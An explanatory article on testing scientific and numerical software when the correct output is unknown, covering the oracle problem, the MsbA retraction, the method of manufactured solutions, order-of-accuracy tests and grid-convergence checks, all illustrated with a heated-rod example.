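# Testing scientific and numerical software when the correct output is unknown

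## Why scientific programs have no answer key

People use scientific software for tasks such as forecasting the weather, estimating the stress in an aircraft wing, and working out the shape of a protein from X-ray measurements. Much of it is simulation, in which a program uses equations that describe a physical system to calculate what the system will do. Sometimes there is no other way to get the numbers. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2014), a review of research on testing such programs, gives the example of nuclear weapons simulation, where engineers rely on code to judge the effect of a modification because they cannot test the weapon in the field.

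Software testers normally run a program on some input and compare its output with what it should have produced. An oracle is whatever lets a tester decide whether the output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a clerk with a calculator and the tax tables. A program that predicts how a new alloy will behave at a temperature nobody has tried has no such oracle, because people wrote it to find an answer they did not have.

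### The oracle assumption

Testers still discuss this difficulty in the terms Elaine Weyuker set out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She argued that much thinking about testing rests on an "oracle assumption", the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether the output of a test is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. The second condition applies to many programs. For example, a person could in principle redo a weather model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, but it would take centuries.

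Weyuker sorted non-testable programs into three classes. The first consists of programs written to find an answer, which include most simulations. The second consists of programs that print so much output that nobody can check all of it, even if each number would be easy to check alone. In the third, the tester is mistaken about what the right output is. Because the apparent oracle is wrong, a correct program may fail its test and a faulty one may pass.

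The term "non-testable" overstates the claim behind it. As Weyuker pointed out, a tester can often be sure that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program that adds up the assets of a large company prints $300, nobody needs the true total to reject it. Such a check is called a partial oracle, and it can be quite precise. Suppose a tester is checking a program that computes sines and does not know the sine of 42°. The sine rises steadily from 0.5 at 30° to about 0.7071 at 45°, so the answer must lie between those two values. The curve also bends downwards over this range, so it stays above the straight line joining the two known points and below the tangent line at 45°. These lines narrow the possible range to between 0.6657 and 0.6701. The check would therefore reject 0.65 but miss 0.668, which is also wrong because the true value is 0.6691.

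Barr and colleagues have a vocabulary for the difference. They imagine a "ground truth", an oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody has except in trivial cases, and they measure real oracles against it. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The sine check is complete and not sound: it never rejects a right answer, but it lets some wrong ones through. A failure is thus conclusive, provided that the tester has applied the check properly, while a pass only rules out the faults that the check is able to see. (Barr and colleagues themselves use "partial" a little differently, for an oracle that can answer for some inputs and not for others.)

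Kanewala and Bieman searched three databases in January 2013, got more than 6,000 hits, and kept 62 studies. Of these, 30% reported oracle problems as an obstacle to testing. The share of programs with oracle problems is probably higher, because many of the 62 papers were about something else. The studies gave five reasons why oracles are lacking, only two of which are Weyuker's. Some programs are written to find unknown answers, so testers have at best an approximate solution to compare against. Others do calculations so involved, or print output so complex, that nobody can say what the output should look like.

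The other three reasons are more particular to science. Some models contain so much uncertainty that a given input has no single correct output, so an expert in the field has to judge whether the program behaved properly. Requirements are often unclear at the start because the research is exploratory, which leaves testers without a written specification from which to derive an oracle. Lastly, computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so even a correct program will rarely match a reference value exactly. Someone has to choose how large a difference to tolerate, which the studies described as hard.

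### A heated rod

It helps to have one problem small enough to follow completely. Most simulations start from a differential equation, which relates a quantity to the rates at which it changes in space or time. Consider a thin rod of length 1. Some process, an electric current perhaps, produces heat along its inside, and the two ends stay at temperature zero. After a while the temperatures stop changing. Let u be the temperature at distance x from the left end. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, at a rate equal to the steepness of the temperature curve multiplied by a number k, the conductivity of the material. Once the temperatures have settled, every short piece of rod must lose heat exactly as fast as the current produces it there, and that balance is the equation

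−k u″ = f for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends.

The user supplies f, the heat produced at each point. The second derivative of the temperature, u″, measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. In this example, k = 1.

A computer cannot store a temperature for each of the infinitely many points on the rod. The programmer therefore picks a grid, a row of evenly spaced points a distance h apart, and replaces the differential equation by ordinary equations for the temperatures at those points alone. This step is discretisation. The usual replacement for the second derivative is the central difference, which uses a point and its two neighbours:

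−k (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) / h² = fᵢ

With 4 intervals, the spacing is 0.25 and 1/h² is 16. The two end temperatures are zero, which leaves three unknowns and three equations: 16(2u₁ − u₂) = f₁, 16(−u₁ + 2u₂ − u₃) = f₂, and 16(2u₃ − u₂) = f₃. These are easy to solve by hand. With 8 intervals there are seven unknowns, and with 16 there are fifteen. The solution of the grid equations generally differs from the solution of the differential equation, and this difference is called the discretisation error.

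Suppose somebody typed the conductivity into the code as 1.01. With 4 intervals, the 16 in each equation becomes 16.16. Nothing else changes, so every temperature is 1/1.01 of the value the correct code would give, about 1% too low. We will test every check that follows on this fault.

Weyuker distinguished three sources of error in a computation like this one: the mathematical model, the program, and the arithmetic. A real rod may lose heat through its sides, which the equation ignores; that is an error of the model. The 1.01 is an error of the program. Round-off, caused by the machine's limited digits, is an error of the arithmetic. Discretisation error does not fit neatly under any of the three, because four intervals may be too few even when the equation is right, the code has no faults and the arithmetic is perfect.

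Three activities deal with these errors. Code verification checks whether the program solves its chosen equations correctly, so it covers the 1.01. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular run, such as the run with 4 intervals. Validation checks, by comparison with the real world, whether the chosen equations describe it well enough for the purpose. For the rod, this would require a laboratory experiment with a heater and thermometers. Kanewala and Bieman found that definitions of verification and validation vary between scientific communities. They also found that scientists tend to regard the code and the model as one thing, so they run the code to assess the model and do not look for faults in the code itself.

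That habit can leave a coding fault hidden, as the rod example shows. Suppose a researcher skips code verification, goes straight to the laboratory, and finds the real rod about 1% hotter than the program predicted. The thermometers or the estimate of the heat supply might be off, so it would be natural to raise f by 1%, which makes calculation and experiment agree. The program now gives the right temperatures for this rod, but the fault is still there, and the calculated heat flow out of the ends will be 1% too high. Kanewala and Bieman cite reports of similar cases, in which scientists believed they had to change the physics in their model or invent a new algorithm, then later discovered a small fault in the code. They list the difficulty of telling a coding fault from a mistake in the model as the main limitation of using experimental results as an oracle.

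### Why a plausible result is weak evidence

Without an oracle, people judge whether the output looks right. This does little to expose the error in the rod code. If the heat supply is uniform, with f = 8 everywhere, the correct temperatures at the three inner grid points are 0.75, 1 and 0.75, but the faulty code prints 0.743, 0.990 and 0.743. The faulty temperatures are still symmetric and highest in the middle, so anyone who has not seen the correct values will find nothing wrong with them.

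Serious faults can go unnoticed, just as a 1% fault can. The best-known example comes from structural biology. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew their *Science* papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across the cell membranes of bacteria (*Retraction*, 2006). Two more retractions followed in other journals, bringing the total to five papers. Other researchers had by then cited the five papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*. The cause was the laboratory's own program, which had changed a sign while processing the X-ray data, so the published structure was the mirror image of the correct one (Ma and Chang, 2007, *Retraction for Ma and Chang*).

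That was a large error, but the intermediate results looked fine. Jeffrey (2009) worked out why in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*. To find a protein's structure, a crystallographer fires X-rays at a crystal and computes a map of where the electrons are. One common method begins by locating a few heavy atoms, and the data always allow two mirror-image arrangements of them. When the sign of certain small differences in the measurements is correct, only the right arrangement gives a readable map, so the crystallographer chooses it. If a program has flipped the sign, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map instead, and a crystallographer who follows the correct procedure chooses that one.

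Jeffrey then used a small program to flip the sign deliberately in measurements from two other proteins, one with very fine detail (a resolution of 1.8 ångströms) and one with much less (3.8), and processed the original and altered data the same way. The statistics that crystallographers watch at this stage were, in his words, "almost indistinguishable". Several depend on the size of the differences, not their sign, so the flip could not affect them. A trained crystallographer would notice in the finer map that the protein's helices wind the wrong way, but this is very hard to see at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution in the first MsbA paper.

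The free R factor later gave a warning. It measures how badly a finished model predicts data that crystallographers have held back. For the MsbA models it was high, at the upper end of the range for comparable structures. The researchers attributed this to disorder in the crystal. To allow for the disorder, they fitted 16 copies of the *E. coli* MsbA model at once, and the free R factor dropped by 7 percentage points. Jeffrey thinks that getting it into a "publishable range" took priority over checking carefully how well the model fitted the map. He also thinks that each published structure influenced the interpretation of the next. Some outsiders had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Expert judgment did in a sense detect the error, but it persuaded nobody until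 September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of a related protein that clearly conflicted with the MsbA models. Geoffrey Chang, who led the laboratory, said that he "didn't question" his software at the time.

A single famous case cannot show how people generally treat plausible results. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this in an experiment with 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. The applicants first read the results of six real trials of school programmes that fitted lessons to each pupil's level. All six had found a benefit, and when asked to guess the effect in a new trial, more than 87% gave a figure in the same range. They then analysed data from that new trial, which Ferman and Finamor had invented. In the data files, 99 stood for a missing test score,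 as noted in an accompanying document. Applicants who overlooked this and treated the 99s as real scores would get a wrong answer.

The files covered two states, with one question on each. Ferman and Finamor had built them so that leaving in the 99s produced a clear benefit in one state, as everybody expected, and a clear harm in the other. With the 99s removed, the effect was close to zero in both. Each applicant saw the states in random order. If people check their code equally whatever the result, the order should not affect how many notice the 99s on the first question.

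The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run the kind of regression the task required. Of those who saw the expected result first, 7.8% noticed the 99s at that question. The share was 1.03 percentage points higher among those who saw the unexpected result first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Ferman and Finamor had preregistered this comparison. They later saw that answers to the second question carried information about the same tendency, and combining both questions gave an estimated increase of 1.41 points, or 18% over the baseline, with a two-sided p-value of 0.051 (0.028 on the one-sided test they had planned). Their headline claim that people are almost 20% more likely to detect an error when it yields an unexpected result is therefore a relative figure on a small base, and it depends on an analysis they added later. The effect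 may well be real, but it is not yet firmly established, and a data exercise for job applicants is quite different from a simulation code that a group has worked on for years.

The low rate of detection seems more worrying than the effect of plausibility on it. About nine in ten of these applicants gave their initial answers to both questions without noticing the 99s, although one of the two results contradicted everything they had just read. A plausible result may make people less likely to look for a fault, but in this experiment an implausible one did not make them much more likely to look.

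### What testers use instead

Scientists do have substitutes for the missing oracle. Kanewala and Bieman found several in wide use: solutions derived mathematically, laboratory results, measurements of natural events, inputs simple enough to check by hand, programs written independently to the same specification, and the scientist's professional judgment. Using professional judgment means looking at the output and deciding, from experience, whether it is reasonable. The reviewed studies describe limitations of this judgment that match the cases above: scientists misinterpret results or lack the data to judge them, some faults change the output too little to be visible, and scientists are not always objective about their own work. Simple inputs may never trigger the rounding and overflow problems that appear in real use.

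Kanewala and Bieman found no empirical study that measured how well any of these widely used substitutes detect subtle faults. They found better evidence for metamorphic testing, in which a tester checks known relations between several runs of the program. Researchers had evaluated it on scientific software, but Kanewala and Bieman found no sign that anyone used it in practice. Systematic testing of any sort was rare, as only 12 of the 62 studies applied any standard kind of software test, such as unit tests, which each exercise one small piece of a program. Of those 12, 8 mentioned just one kind.

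All of that describes the literature up to January 2013. For *Testing Research Software*, Eisty, Kanewala and Carver (2025) surveyed research software developers, asking them to rank testing tasks by difficulty and explain what made them hard. They first interviewed 12 experts to draw up realistic answer options and tried the questionnaire on five developers from different fields. Judging whether a test's output is correct was still among the three main challenges, along with designing test cases and judging how good the tests are. The developers were generally unfamiliar with existing testing tools. Eisty and colleagues consider most of these tools, which industry built for software with clear specifications, inadequate for research code.

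## Manufactured solutions: building a problem whose answer is known

Some equations have exact solutions that can be worked out on paper. These are the closest thing to an answer key for a simulation code, because a tester can run the code on the same problem and compare the results, but there are few of them. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, points out that exact solutions to complicated equations often depend on large simplifications. His example is Couette flow, the flow between two parallel plates when one of them slides. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, so its second derivative is zero. The term for friction inside the fluid contains that second derivative, so if its coefficient is wrong, the code multiplies the wrong value by zero and still passes the test.

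Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, calls some early accuracy claims for commercial flow codes misleading because they rested on simple flows that left some terms of the equations untested.

The method of manufactured solutions gets around the shortage of problems with known answers by working backwards. The tester first chooses a function to serve as the answer, which need not be physically realistic, and substitutes it into the equation. The function usually does not satisfy the equation, so the substitution leaves a remainder. The tester adds this remainder to the equation as a known source term, which makes the chosen function an exact solution of the amended equation.

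The rod is an easy case because its equation, −k u″ = f, already has a source term, the heat supply f. Suppose the tester chooses u = sin πx, which is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin πx, so with k = 1, a heat supply of f = π² sin πx produces exactly the chosen temperatures. The tester gives the program this f and knows that the midpoint temperature should be 1.

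Many equations have no source term to begin with. Roache's first example is the Burgers equation, a simple stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

He chooses the travelling wave U = A + sin(x − Ct), where A and C are constants and t is time. Substituting it on the left does not give zero. With B short for x − Ct, it gives

Q = −C cos B + (A + sin B) cos B + α sin B

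When Q replaces the zero on the right-hand side, the wave is an exact solution of the equation. Roache then uses the same wave for an equation with an added turbulence term, which needs only a new Q. He also shows that sin(t)·eˣ, which looks nothing like a flow, works just as well as a solution for the Burgers equation.

People were slow to accept the method, partly because it sounds circular, according to Roache. The tester builds the problem from the answer, but the program is never given that answer. It takes the source term and the boundary values and calculates the temperatures by solving the grid equations, as it would for any user. In 1984, Roache and Stanly Steinberg applied the method to about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that another program had generated. Roache says this was too much code to check by reading.

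### The six steps

Roy sets out the procedure in six steps, shown here with the rod as the example:

1. Choose the form of the equations: −k u″ = f, with k = 1 and both ends at zero.
2. Choose the manufactured solution: u = sin πx.
3. Derive the modified equations: f = π² sin πx.
4. Solve the grid equations on several grids: 4, 8 and 16 intervals, say.
5. Work out the discretisation error on each grid by comparing the output with the chosen solution.
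6. Check whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.

The last step is needed because even a correct program will not print exactly 1 at the midpoint. With 4 intervals, the heat supply at the three inner points is 6.979, 9.870 and 6.979. The problem is symmetric, so u₃ = u₁ and two equations remain: 16(2u₁ − u₂) = 6.979 and 32(u₂ − u₁) = 9.870. Their solution is u₁ = 0.7446 and u₂ = 1.0530. The midpoint temperature is 5% too high even though the code is correct. The tester therefore needs a way to distinguish the error expected from a correct program from an error caused by a bug.

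### How fast the error should shrink

Theory provides one through the Taylor expansion, which expresses a smooth function at a nearby point in terms of its derivatives:

u(x + h) = u + h u′ + (h²/2) u″ + (h³/6) u‴ + (h⁴/24) u⁽⁴⁾ + …

The expansion of u(x − h) has the same terms, except that those with odd powers of h change sign. Adding the two therefore cancels the odd powers. Subtracting 2u and dividing by h² then gives

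[u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h² = u″ + (h²/12) u⁽⁴⁾ + …

The left side is the central difference that the program uses. The right side is the second derivative it approximates, followed by the truncation error, whose largest term is proportional to h². The power of h in that term is the formal order of accuracy, here 2. Halving the spacing should therefore divide the discretisation error by about 4. For the rod, the midpoint error should be close to π²h²/12, which is 0.051 for 4 intervals. The program's actual error was 0.053.

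Roy derives the formal order in the same way for heat conduction when temperatures are still changing. The program then also advances in small time steps Δt. The leading error terms of the simplest scheme are proportional to Δt and to h², so it is first order in time and second order in space.

The observed order comes from the program's output. If the error on a grid is roughly C·hᵖ for some constant C, then dividing the error on a coarse grid by the error on a fine one removes C. Let E₁ be the error on the fine grid, E₂ the error on the coarse grid, and r the ratio of the coarse spacing to the fine one. Then E₂/E₁ = rᵖ, and taking logarithms gives

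p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

Two grids are enough for one value of p, because the tester knows the exact answer and can calculate both errors outright. Here are the midpoint temperatures for the correct rod code and for the code with the conductivity typed as 1.01:

| Intervals | Correct code | Error | Error falls by a factor of | p | Faulty code | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05303 | 0.05303 | | | 1.04260 | 0.04260 |
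| 8 | 1.01295 | 0.01295 | 4.10 | 2.03 | 1.00292 | 0.00292 |
| 16 | 1.00322 | 0.00322 | 4.02 | 2.01 | 0.99329 | −0.00671 |
| 32 | 1.00080 | 0.00080 | 4.01 | 2.00 | 0.99089 | −0.00911 |

The correct code's order of accuracy approaches 2, as it should. The faulty code's result approaches 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, so it fails the test because its error levels off at about 0.0099.

The faulty column also shows why two grids can be too few. A coarse grid makes the temperatures too high and the fault makes them too low, and with 8 intervals the two effects nearly cancel. A tester who used only the grids with 4 and 8 intervals would calculate p = 3.9 instead of the expected 2, and could mistake this for unusually good accuracy. The error grows on the next grid, which rules out that explanation.

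A correct code can also fail to reach its formal order. Roy's reasons include a solution that is not smooth enough and grids so coarse that the smaller terms in the expansion still matter. Many programs solve their grid equations by repeated approximation, and stopping too early leaves an error. Round-off adds another. Roy advises keeping each of these two errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. For the rod with 32 intervals, this means the computed solution of the grid equations must be accurate to within about 0.000008.

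### Why the order test is the strictest

Roy ranks four criteria for judging a code, following Knupp and Salari (2003), *Verification of Computer Codes in Computational Science and Engineering*. The weakest is expert judgment, where someone looks at the output and decides whether it seems right. As the example of the uniformly heated rod showed, an expert can't detect a 1% fault this way.

In error quantification, which comes next, the tester compares the output with an exact or highly accurate solution and decides whether the difference is small enough. But on the grid with 8 intervals, the faulty rod code is off by 0.003 and the correct one by 0.013, so a tester who used only that grid would prefer the faulty code.

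The third criterion, convergence, requires the error to shrink towards zero as the grid gets finer. The 1.01 already fails this criterion if the tester uses enough grids. The fourth and strictest criterion, order of accuracy, requires the error to shrink at the expected rate.

The order test can catch mistakes that the convergence test misses. Suppose instead that the conductivity is right, but the program makes an easy off-by-one mistake and reads the heat supply from the next grid point to the right. As the grid gets finer, that point moves closer and the error tends to zero, so the code passes the convergence test. At x = 0.75, however, the errors with 4, 8 and 16 intervals are 0.335, 0.126 and 0.052. They fall by factors of 2.7 and then 2.4, approaching 2, which is first-order behaviour in a code that should be second order. Only the fourth criterion exposes this fault. In practice, a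 user who refines the grid gains much less accuracy than the method should deliver.

At the midpoint, the same faulty code has errors of 0.255, 0.064 and 0.016, which fall by a factor of almost exactly 4 each time. The symmetry of sin πx cancels the first-order part of the error at that one point, so a tester who checked only the midpoint would pass the faulty code. This is a good reason to measure the error over the whole grid. Roy does this using both the largest error at any point and the root-mean-square error over all points.

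### Choosing a solution that can expose a fault

Not every function makes a good manufactured solution. The parabola u = x(1 − x) looks like a natural choice for the rod, since it is simple and zero at both ends. Its second derivative is −2, so the matching heat supply is f = 2 everywhere. But its fourth derivative is zero, as are all the higher ones, and so the truncation error vanishes. The correct code gives a midpoint temperature of exactly 0.25 on every grid. The formula for p then asks for the logarithm of zero divided by zero, or in practice of one round-off error divided by another, and there is no order to observe. (The uniformly heated rod had the same parabola multiplied by 4 as its solution, which is why its correct temperatures were such round numbers.)

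A test with the parabola would still detect the 1.01, since the midpoint would come out as 0.2475 on every grid. It would not detect the off-by-one mistake, because the heat supply is the same at every point and reading it from the wrong one does not change the result.

Problems that the code should solve exactly are useful because any discrepancy beyond round-off points to a mistake, and the tester does not need a series of grids to see it. Pautz (2001), in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, used such problems to test Attila, a Los Alamos code that calculates how radiation travels through matter. He found mistakes in the input routines, a division by zero when two scattering coefficients were equal, and wrong handling of certain boundary data. He then went on to problems with a truncation error and measured the order of accuracy. The parabola can serve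 in the same way as a quick first test of the rod code, before the sine.

For the order test, Roy recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, which let a correct code reach its formal order on fairly coarse grids. None of the derivatives in the equations should vanish, but this condition is easy to violate in several dimensions. Roache points out that if a solution is a sum of one function of time, one of x and one of y, the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero however elaborate those functions are. The test would then miss a mistake in a term containing that derivative, just as it would with Couette flow.

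The terms of the equations should also be of roughly similar size, because a large term can hide a mistake in a small one until the grid is extremely fine. NETL's *MMS Procedure Overview*, a guide from a US government energy laboratory, applies the same rule to the pieces of the solution. Finally, the solution must not make the program fail. For instance, if the code takes the square root of the temperature, the temperature must stay positive.

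None of these rules requires the problem to be physically possible. Code verification checks whether the program solves its equations, and Pautz notes that the program handles real and artificial problems in the same way. Roache argues that realistic solutions are often worse for this purpose, because in nature some terms tend to be very small. He accepts that a tester can invent a realistic-looking solution to satisfy a manager or a regulator, but he calls such realism "window dressing". He also thinks it is risky, because it encourages the belief that realism matters in code verification and starts arguments over how much is enough.

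### What the method has caught

The fullest worked case is *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004), which tested two gas-flow codes, Premo and Wind. Premo was being developed for the US programme that maintains the country's nuclear weapons without test explosions. Wind came from an alliance that included an Air Force centre, NASA and Boeing. Both codes should be second-order accurate in space.

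They began with the Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction. They chose sines and cosines as the solution for density, pressure and the two velocity components, with the gas moving at around 800 metres per second along both axes of a square one metre wide. The source term for the conservation of mass alone fills several lines, so they used the algebra program Mathematica to derive all the source terms and write them as Fortran. They ran both codes on five grids, from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129, halving the spacing each time.

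The error in density fell by about a factor of four at each refinement. Premo's observed order approached 2, while Wind's seemed to end up slightly above 2. Roy thinks finer grids are needed to be sure of Wind's order. On the finest grid, the largest errors in Premo's density were about 0.01%.

The second problem used the Navier-Stokes equations, which add friction and heat conduction. They set the viscosity to 10 in standard units, roughly half a million times that of air. No real gas is this viscous, but the high value makes the friction terms about as large as the others, so a mistake in them shows up on a grid coarse enough to run in practice. Both codes again approached second order.

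The study also found mistakes that nobody had planted. One switched off a correction in the part of the code that estimates values between grid points whenever the user set a particular option to zero. The code then behaved as first order, much like the rod code with the off-by-one mistake. In another case, the code had activated terms for a constant rotation that wasn't part of the problem, and the resulting errors did not shrink in any regular way. A tester who checked only for convergence would have missed the first mistake, because an error that shrinks at first order still goes to zero.

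Roy and colleagues limit their claims about the codes to what they tested. They used uniform grids and steady flows with constant viscosity and conductivity, so they did not test curved or uneven grids, accuracy in time, or variable material properties.

We cannot tell how many mistakes testers miss from the ones they happen to find. Salari and Knupp (2000), *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, provides some evidence from a small blind test. Salari had written and verified a Navier-Stokes code with many options. Knupp planted mistakes in it, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what Knupp had changed.

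Roache reports 21 cases. In one of them, a placebo, Knupp had changed nothing, and in several the mistake was outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step. Salari detected all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. Several others went undetected, as Roache says one should expect, because they did not affect the order of convergence. A mistake that only makes an iterative solver take longer is of this kind, since the solver still reaches the same answer.

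Ten out of ten is a good result, but Salari and Knupp's claim that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy is close to true by definition. If the test problem exercises the faulty line and the grids are fine enough, a mistake that changes the order has to change the observed order. The blind test does not show how many of the mistakes that programmers make by accident change the order, because Knupp picked the mistakes himself. The accidental mistakes in Premo and Wind's tests and in Attila are better evidence on this point, but there is no count of those that went undetected.

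The test can be overly sensitive. Roache describes codes in which using a less accurate formula at a single boundary point hardly changed the size of the error but reduced the whole solution to first-order accuracy. He finds that people who at first doubt that the test can detect subtle mistakes often end up complaining that it detects too much.

When Pautz tested the code Attila, his results at first converged at the wrong rate because he had entered the source term as plain values where the code's method required a weighted average. After he corrected this, the errors in the average values for each grid cell were second order, although he and his colleagues had expected third. The expectation was wrong because their earlier analysis had not covered problems in several dimensions, where third-order behaviour holds only for quantities added up or averaged over the whole problem. A mismatch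 between observed and formal order can therefore come from a mistake in the code, the test or the theory.

### Limits, and what people have done about them

A tester often has to change the program to test it. If the rod code accepted only uniform heating, somebody would have to add a way to enter f = π² sin πx before the sine test could begin. Each option that changes the equations also needs new source terms. Roache quotes a reviewer, Rider, who objects that this puts a large burden on development teams and that the source terms are prone to error. Roache also describes a 2007 study by Bond and colleagues that gives the second objection some support. In that study, the algebra software wrote its constants with too few digits, which spoiled the first round of testing.

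Roache accepts that the method is a burden but thinks the older approach takes more work. For a hypothetical code with 100 combinations of options, testing each one on ten simplified classical problems takes 1,000 series of runs, while using one manufactured solution that exercises every term takes 100. The saving depends on testers otherwise running all ten problems, which many probably do not. Some projects have made the method routine. PyLith is an open-source program for simulating deformation of the Earth's crust, and its *Method of Manufactured Solutions* explains that the leftover is added to the equations as a body force, a force that acts throughout the material as gravity does. But Roache also reports that Roy reconsidered in 2015 whether users may assume that a commercial, open-source or government code has gone through verification, and concluded that they generally may not.

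*Code Verification Using the Residual Formulation of the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, which presents work by Burg and Murali from 2004, describes a way to reduce the computation in these runs by substituting the exact solution into the grid equations and checking what is left over, without solving them. For the correct rod code, substituting sin πx leaves values of 0.497, 0.126 and 0.032 at the midpoint with 4, 8 and 16 intervals, which fall by a factor of about 4 each time. However, this does not test the part of the program that solves the equations.

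Roache thinks verification can be finished, like the proof of a theorem. Once a code has passed a test on a problem that exercises every term, he sees little point in testing it on simpler ones. The result holds only for the options tested, and only until somebody edits the code. He notes that people at some large computing centres repeat such tests daily.

The same manufactured solution can test several kinds of boundary condition, because the tester can calculate the boundary values from the solution. For the rod, the tester can fix the temperature at zero on the left and the slope of the temperature curve at −π on the right, and the answer is still sin πx. If a program's boundary conditions are built in, the tester can often choose a solution that already satisfies them. However, the choice of boundary conditions can limit what the test covers. In their Navier-Stokes problem, Roy and colleagues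 fixed every quantity at every edge, which is more than the physics of such a flow would normally allow. The interior still converged at second order, but the runs did not test the boundary conditions that a user would need for a realistic flow.

Shocks, which are abrupt jumps in pressure and density such as the one in front of a supersonic aircraft, are harder to handle because a Taylor expansion does not work across a jump. Methods that are second order elsewhere can drop to first order there. In 2004 Roy called such non-smooth problems an open research issue. Some testers check the shock-handling part of the code separately, on flows whose shocks have known solutions, and the rest with smooth manufactured solutions. This saves much work, but the tester has to know enough about the structure of the code to argue that the two parts do not affect each other, and Roache admits that reviewers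 and regulators are harder to convince. Others build the jump into the manufactured solution. Roache cites Woods and Starkey, who did this in 2015 by dividing up the regions over which they integrated the source term.

Code that is correct but slow also passes the test. A solver that needs ten times as many iterations as it should will still reach the same temperatures. Roy lists efficiency and robustness (whether the code keeps running on difficult problems) among the things that manufactured solutions generally cannot test. Roache does not count this as a gap in verification because such faults do not affect accuracy, though they may still matter to a research group that pays for computer time.

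Programs that use random numbers need a different approach. *Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026) deals with codes that simulate a plasma, a gas containing charged particles. Such a code follows many simulated particles, calculates the electric field on a grid, and picks pairs of particles at random to collide. The error comes partly from the grid and the time step and partly from chance, so the error does not follow a single power of h. At each step, collisions leave most particles unaffected and send a few off in unpredictable directions, which no fixed source term could match.

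Earlier researchers chose a distribution for the particles as a whole and adjusted each simulated particle's weight, the number of real particles it represents, to match. Freno and colleagues avoid this because weights can become negative and some collision routines depend on them. Instead, they give each particle a known path. At the start, they draw random numbers between 0 and 1 for each particle and treat them as its ranks in the chosen distributions of position and velocity. A particle with a position rank of 0.3 is always at the point with 30% of the distribution to its left, even as the distribution changes shape. This determines the particle's path, and a source term in its equations of motion makes that path the exact solution.

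The collision test runs the random routine many times at each step and compares the average result with the expected change in velocity, which is derived mathematically. It uses an invented law for how likely particles are to collide and at what angles they scatter, chosen to make the formula for the expected change simple enough to use.

Averaging can also hide errors. In the formula Freno and colleagues use, the expected change depends on the polar scattering angle only through the average of its cosine, so a routine that drew angles from the wrong distribution could still give the right average. To help find coding errors, they also check how the distribution of angles converges. They report that the approach works in three dimensions, with and without collisions, and on versions of the code with deliberate errors. So far it covers elastic collisions between pairs of particles of a single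 kind. Testing many plasma codes would require extending it to several kinds of particles and to collisions that lose energy.

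## Convergence under refinement when no exact answer exists

A manufactured solution tests a code on a problem made up for the test. The problem the user cares about still has no known answer, and a correct code can give a poor one if the grid is too coarse. Checking each calculation is called solution verification, and the usual method is to run the same problem on several grids and see how the output changes. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, says that buyers of commercial flow codes often expect a really good code to spare them this tedious work, and that salespeople sometimes encourage that expectation.

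### Three grids in place of an exact answer

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the values of one quantity, such as the midpoint temperature, on a fine, a medium and a coarse grid. Each spacing is r times the next finer one. If the error on a grid with spacing h is roughly C·hᵖ, as before, and F is the unknown exact value, then

f₁ = F + C hᵖ

f₂ = F + C hᵖ rᵖ

f₃ = F + C hᵖ r²ᵖ

Subtracting neighbouring lines removes F. It leaves f₂ − f₁ = C hᵖ (rᵖ − 1) and f₃ − f₂ = C hᵖ rᵖ (rᵖ − 1), and the second difference is rᵖ times the first. Therefore

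p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

With a manufactured solution, two grids were enough to measure the order. Here the third grid makes up for the missing answer.

Suppose the user of the rod code enters the heat supply π² sin πx without knowing that the temperature should be sin πx. With 4, 8 and 16 intervals, the correct code gives midpoint temperatures of 1.05303, 1.01295 and 1.00322. The differences are 0.04008 and 0.00973, their ratio is 4.12, and p is 2.04. This is close to the formal order of 2, so the output is changing as the theory predicts.

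The same equations give an estimate of F. The first difference, divided by rᵖ − 1, is the error C hᵖ on the fine grid, and subtracting it from the fine-grid value gives

F ≈ f₁ − (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation. According to Roy, Lewis Fry Richardson first used it to find the stresses in a masonry dam from two solutions he had worked out by hand. For the rod, with p = 2, the divisor is 3 and the estimate is 1.00322 − 0.00324 = 0.99998. The central difference has no odd powers of h in its error, so removing the h² term leaves an error of order h⁴. Extrapolating from the two coarser grids gives 0.99959, and halving the spacing cut the error in the estimate by a factor of 16.

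Roache uses the extrapolation only to estimate the error in f₁. He does not report the extrapolated value as the result because, as Graham de Vahl Davis had pointed out, the extrapolated values at the different grid points no longer satisfy any set of grid equations together.

### From an error estimate to an error band

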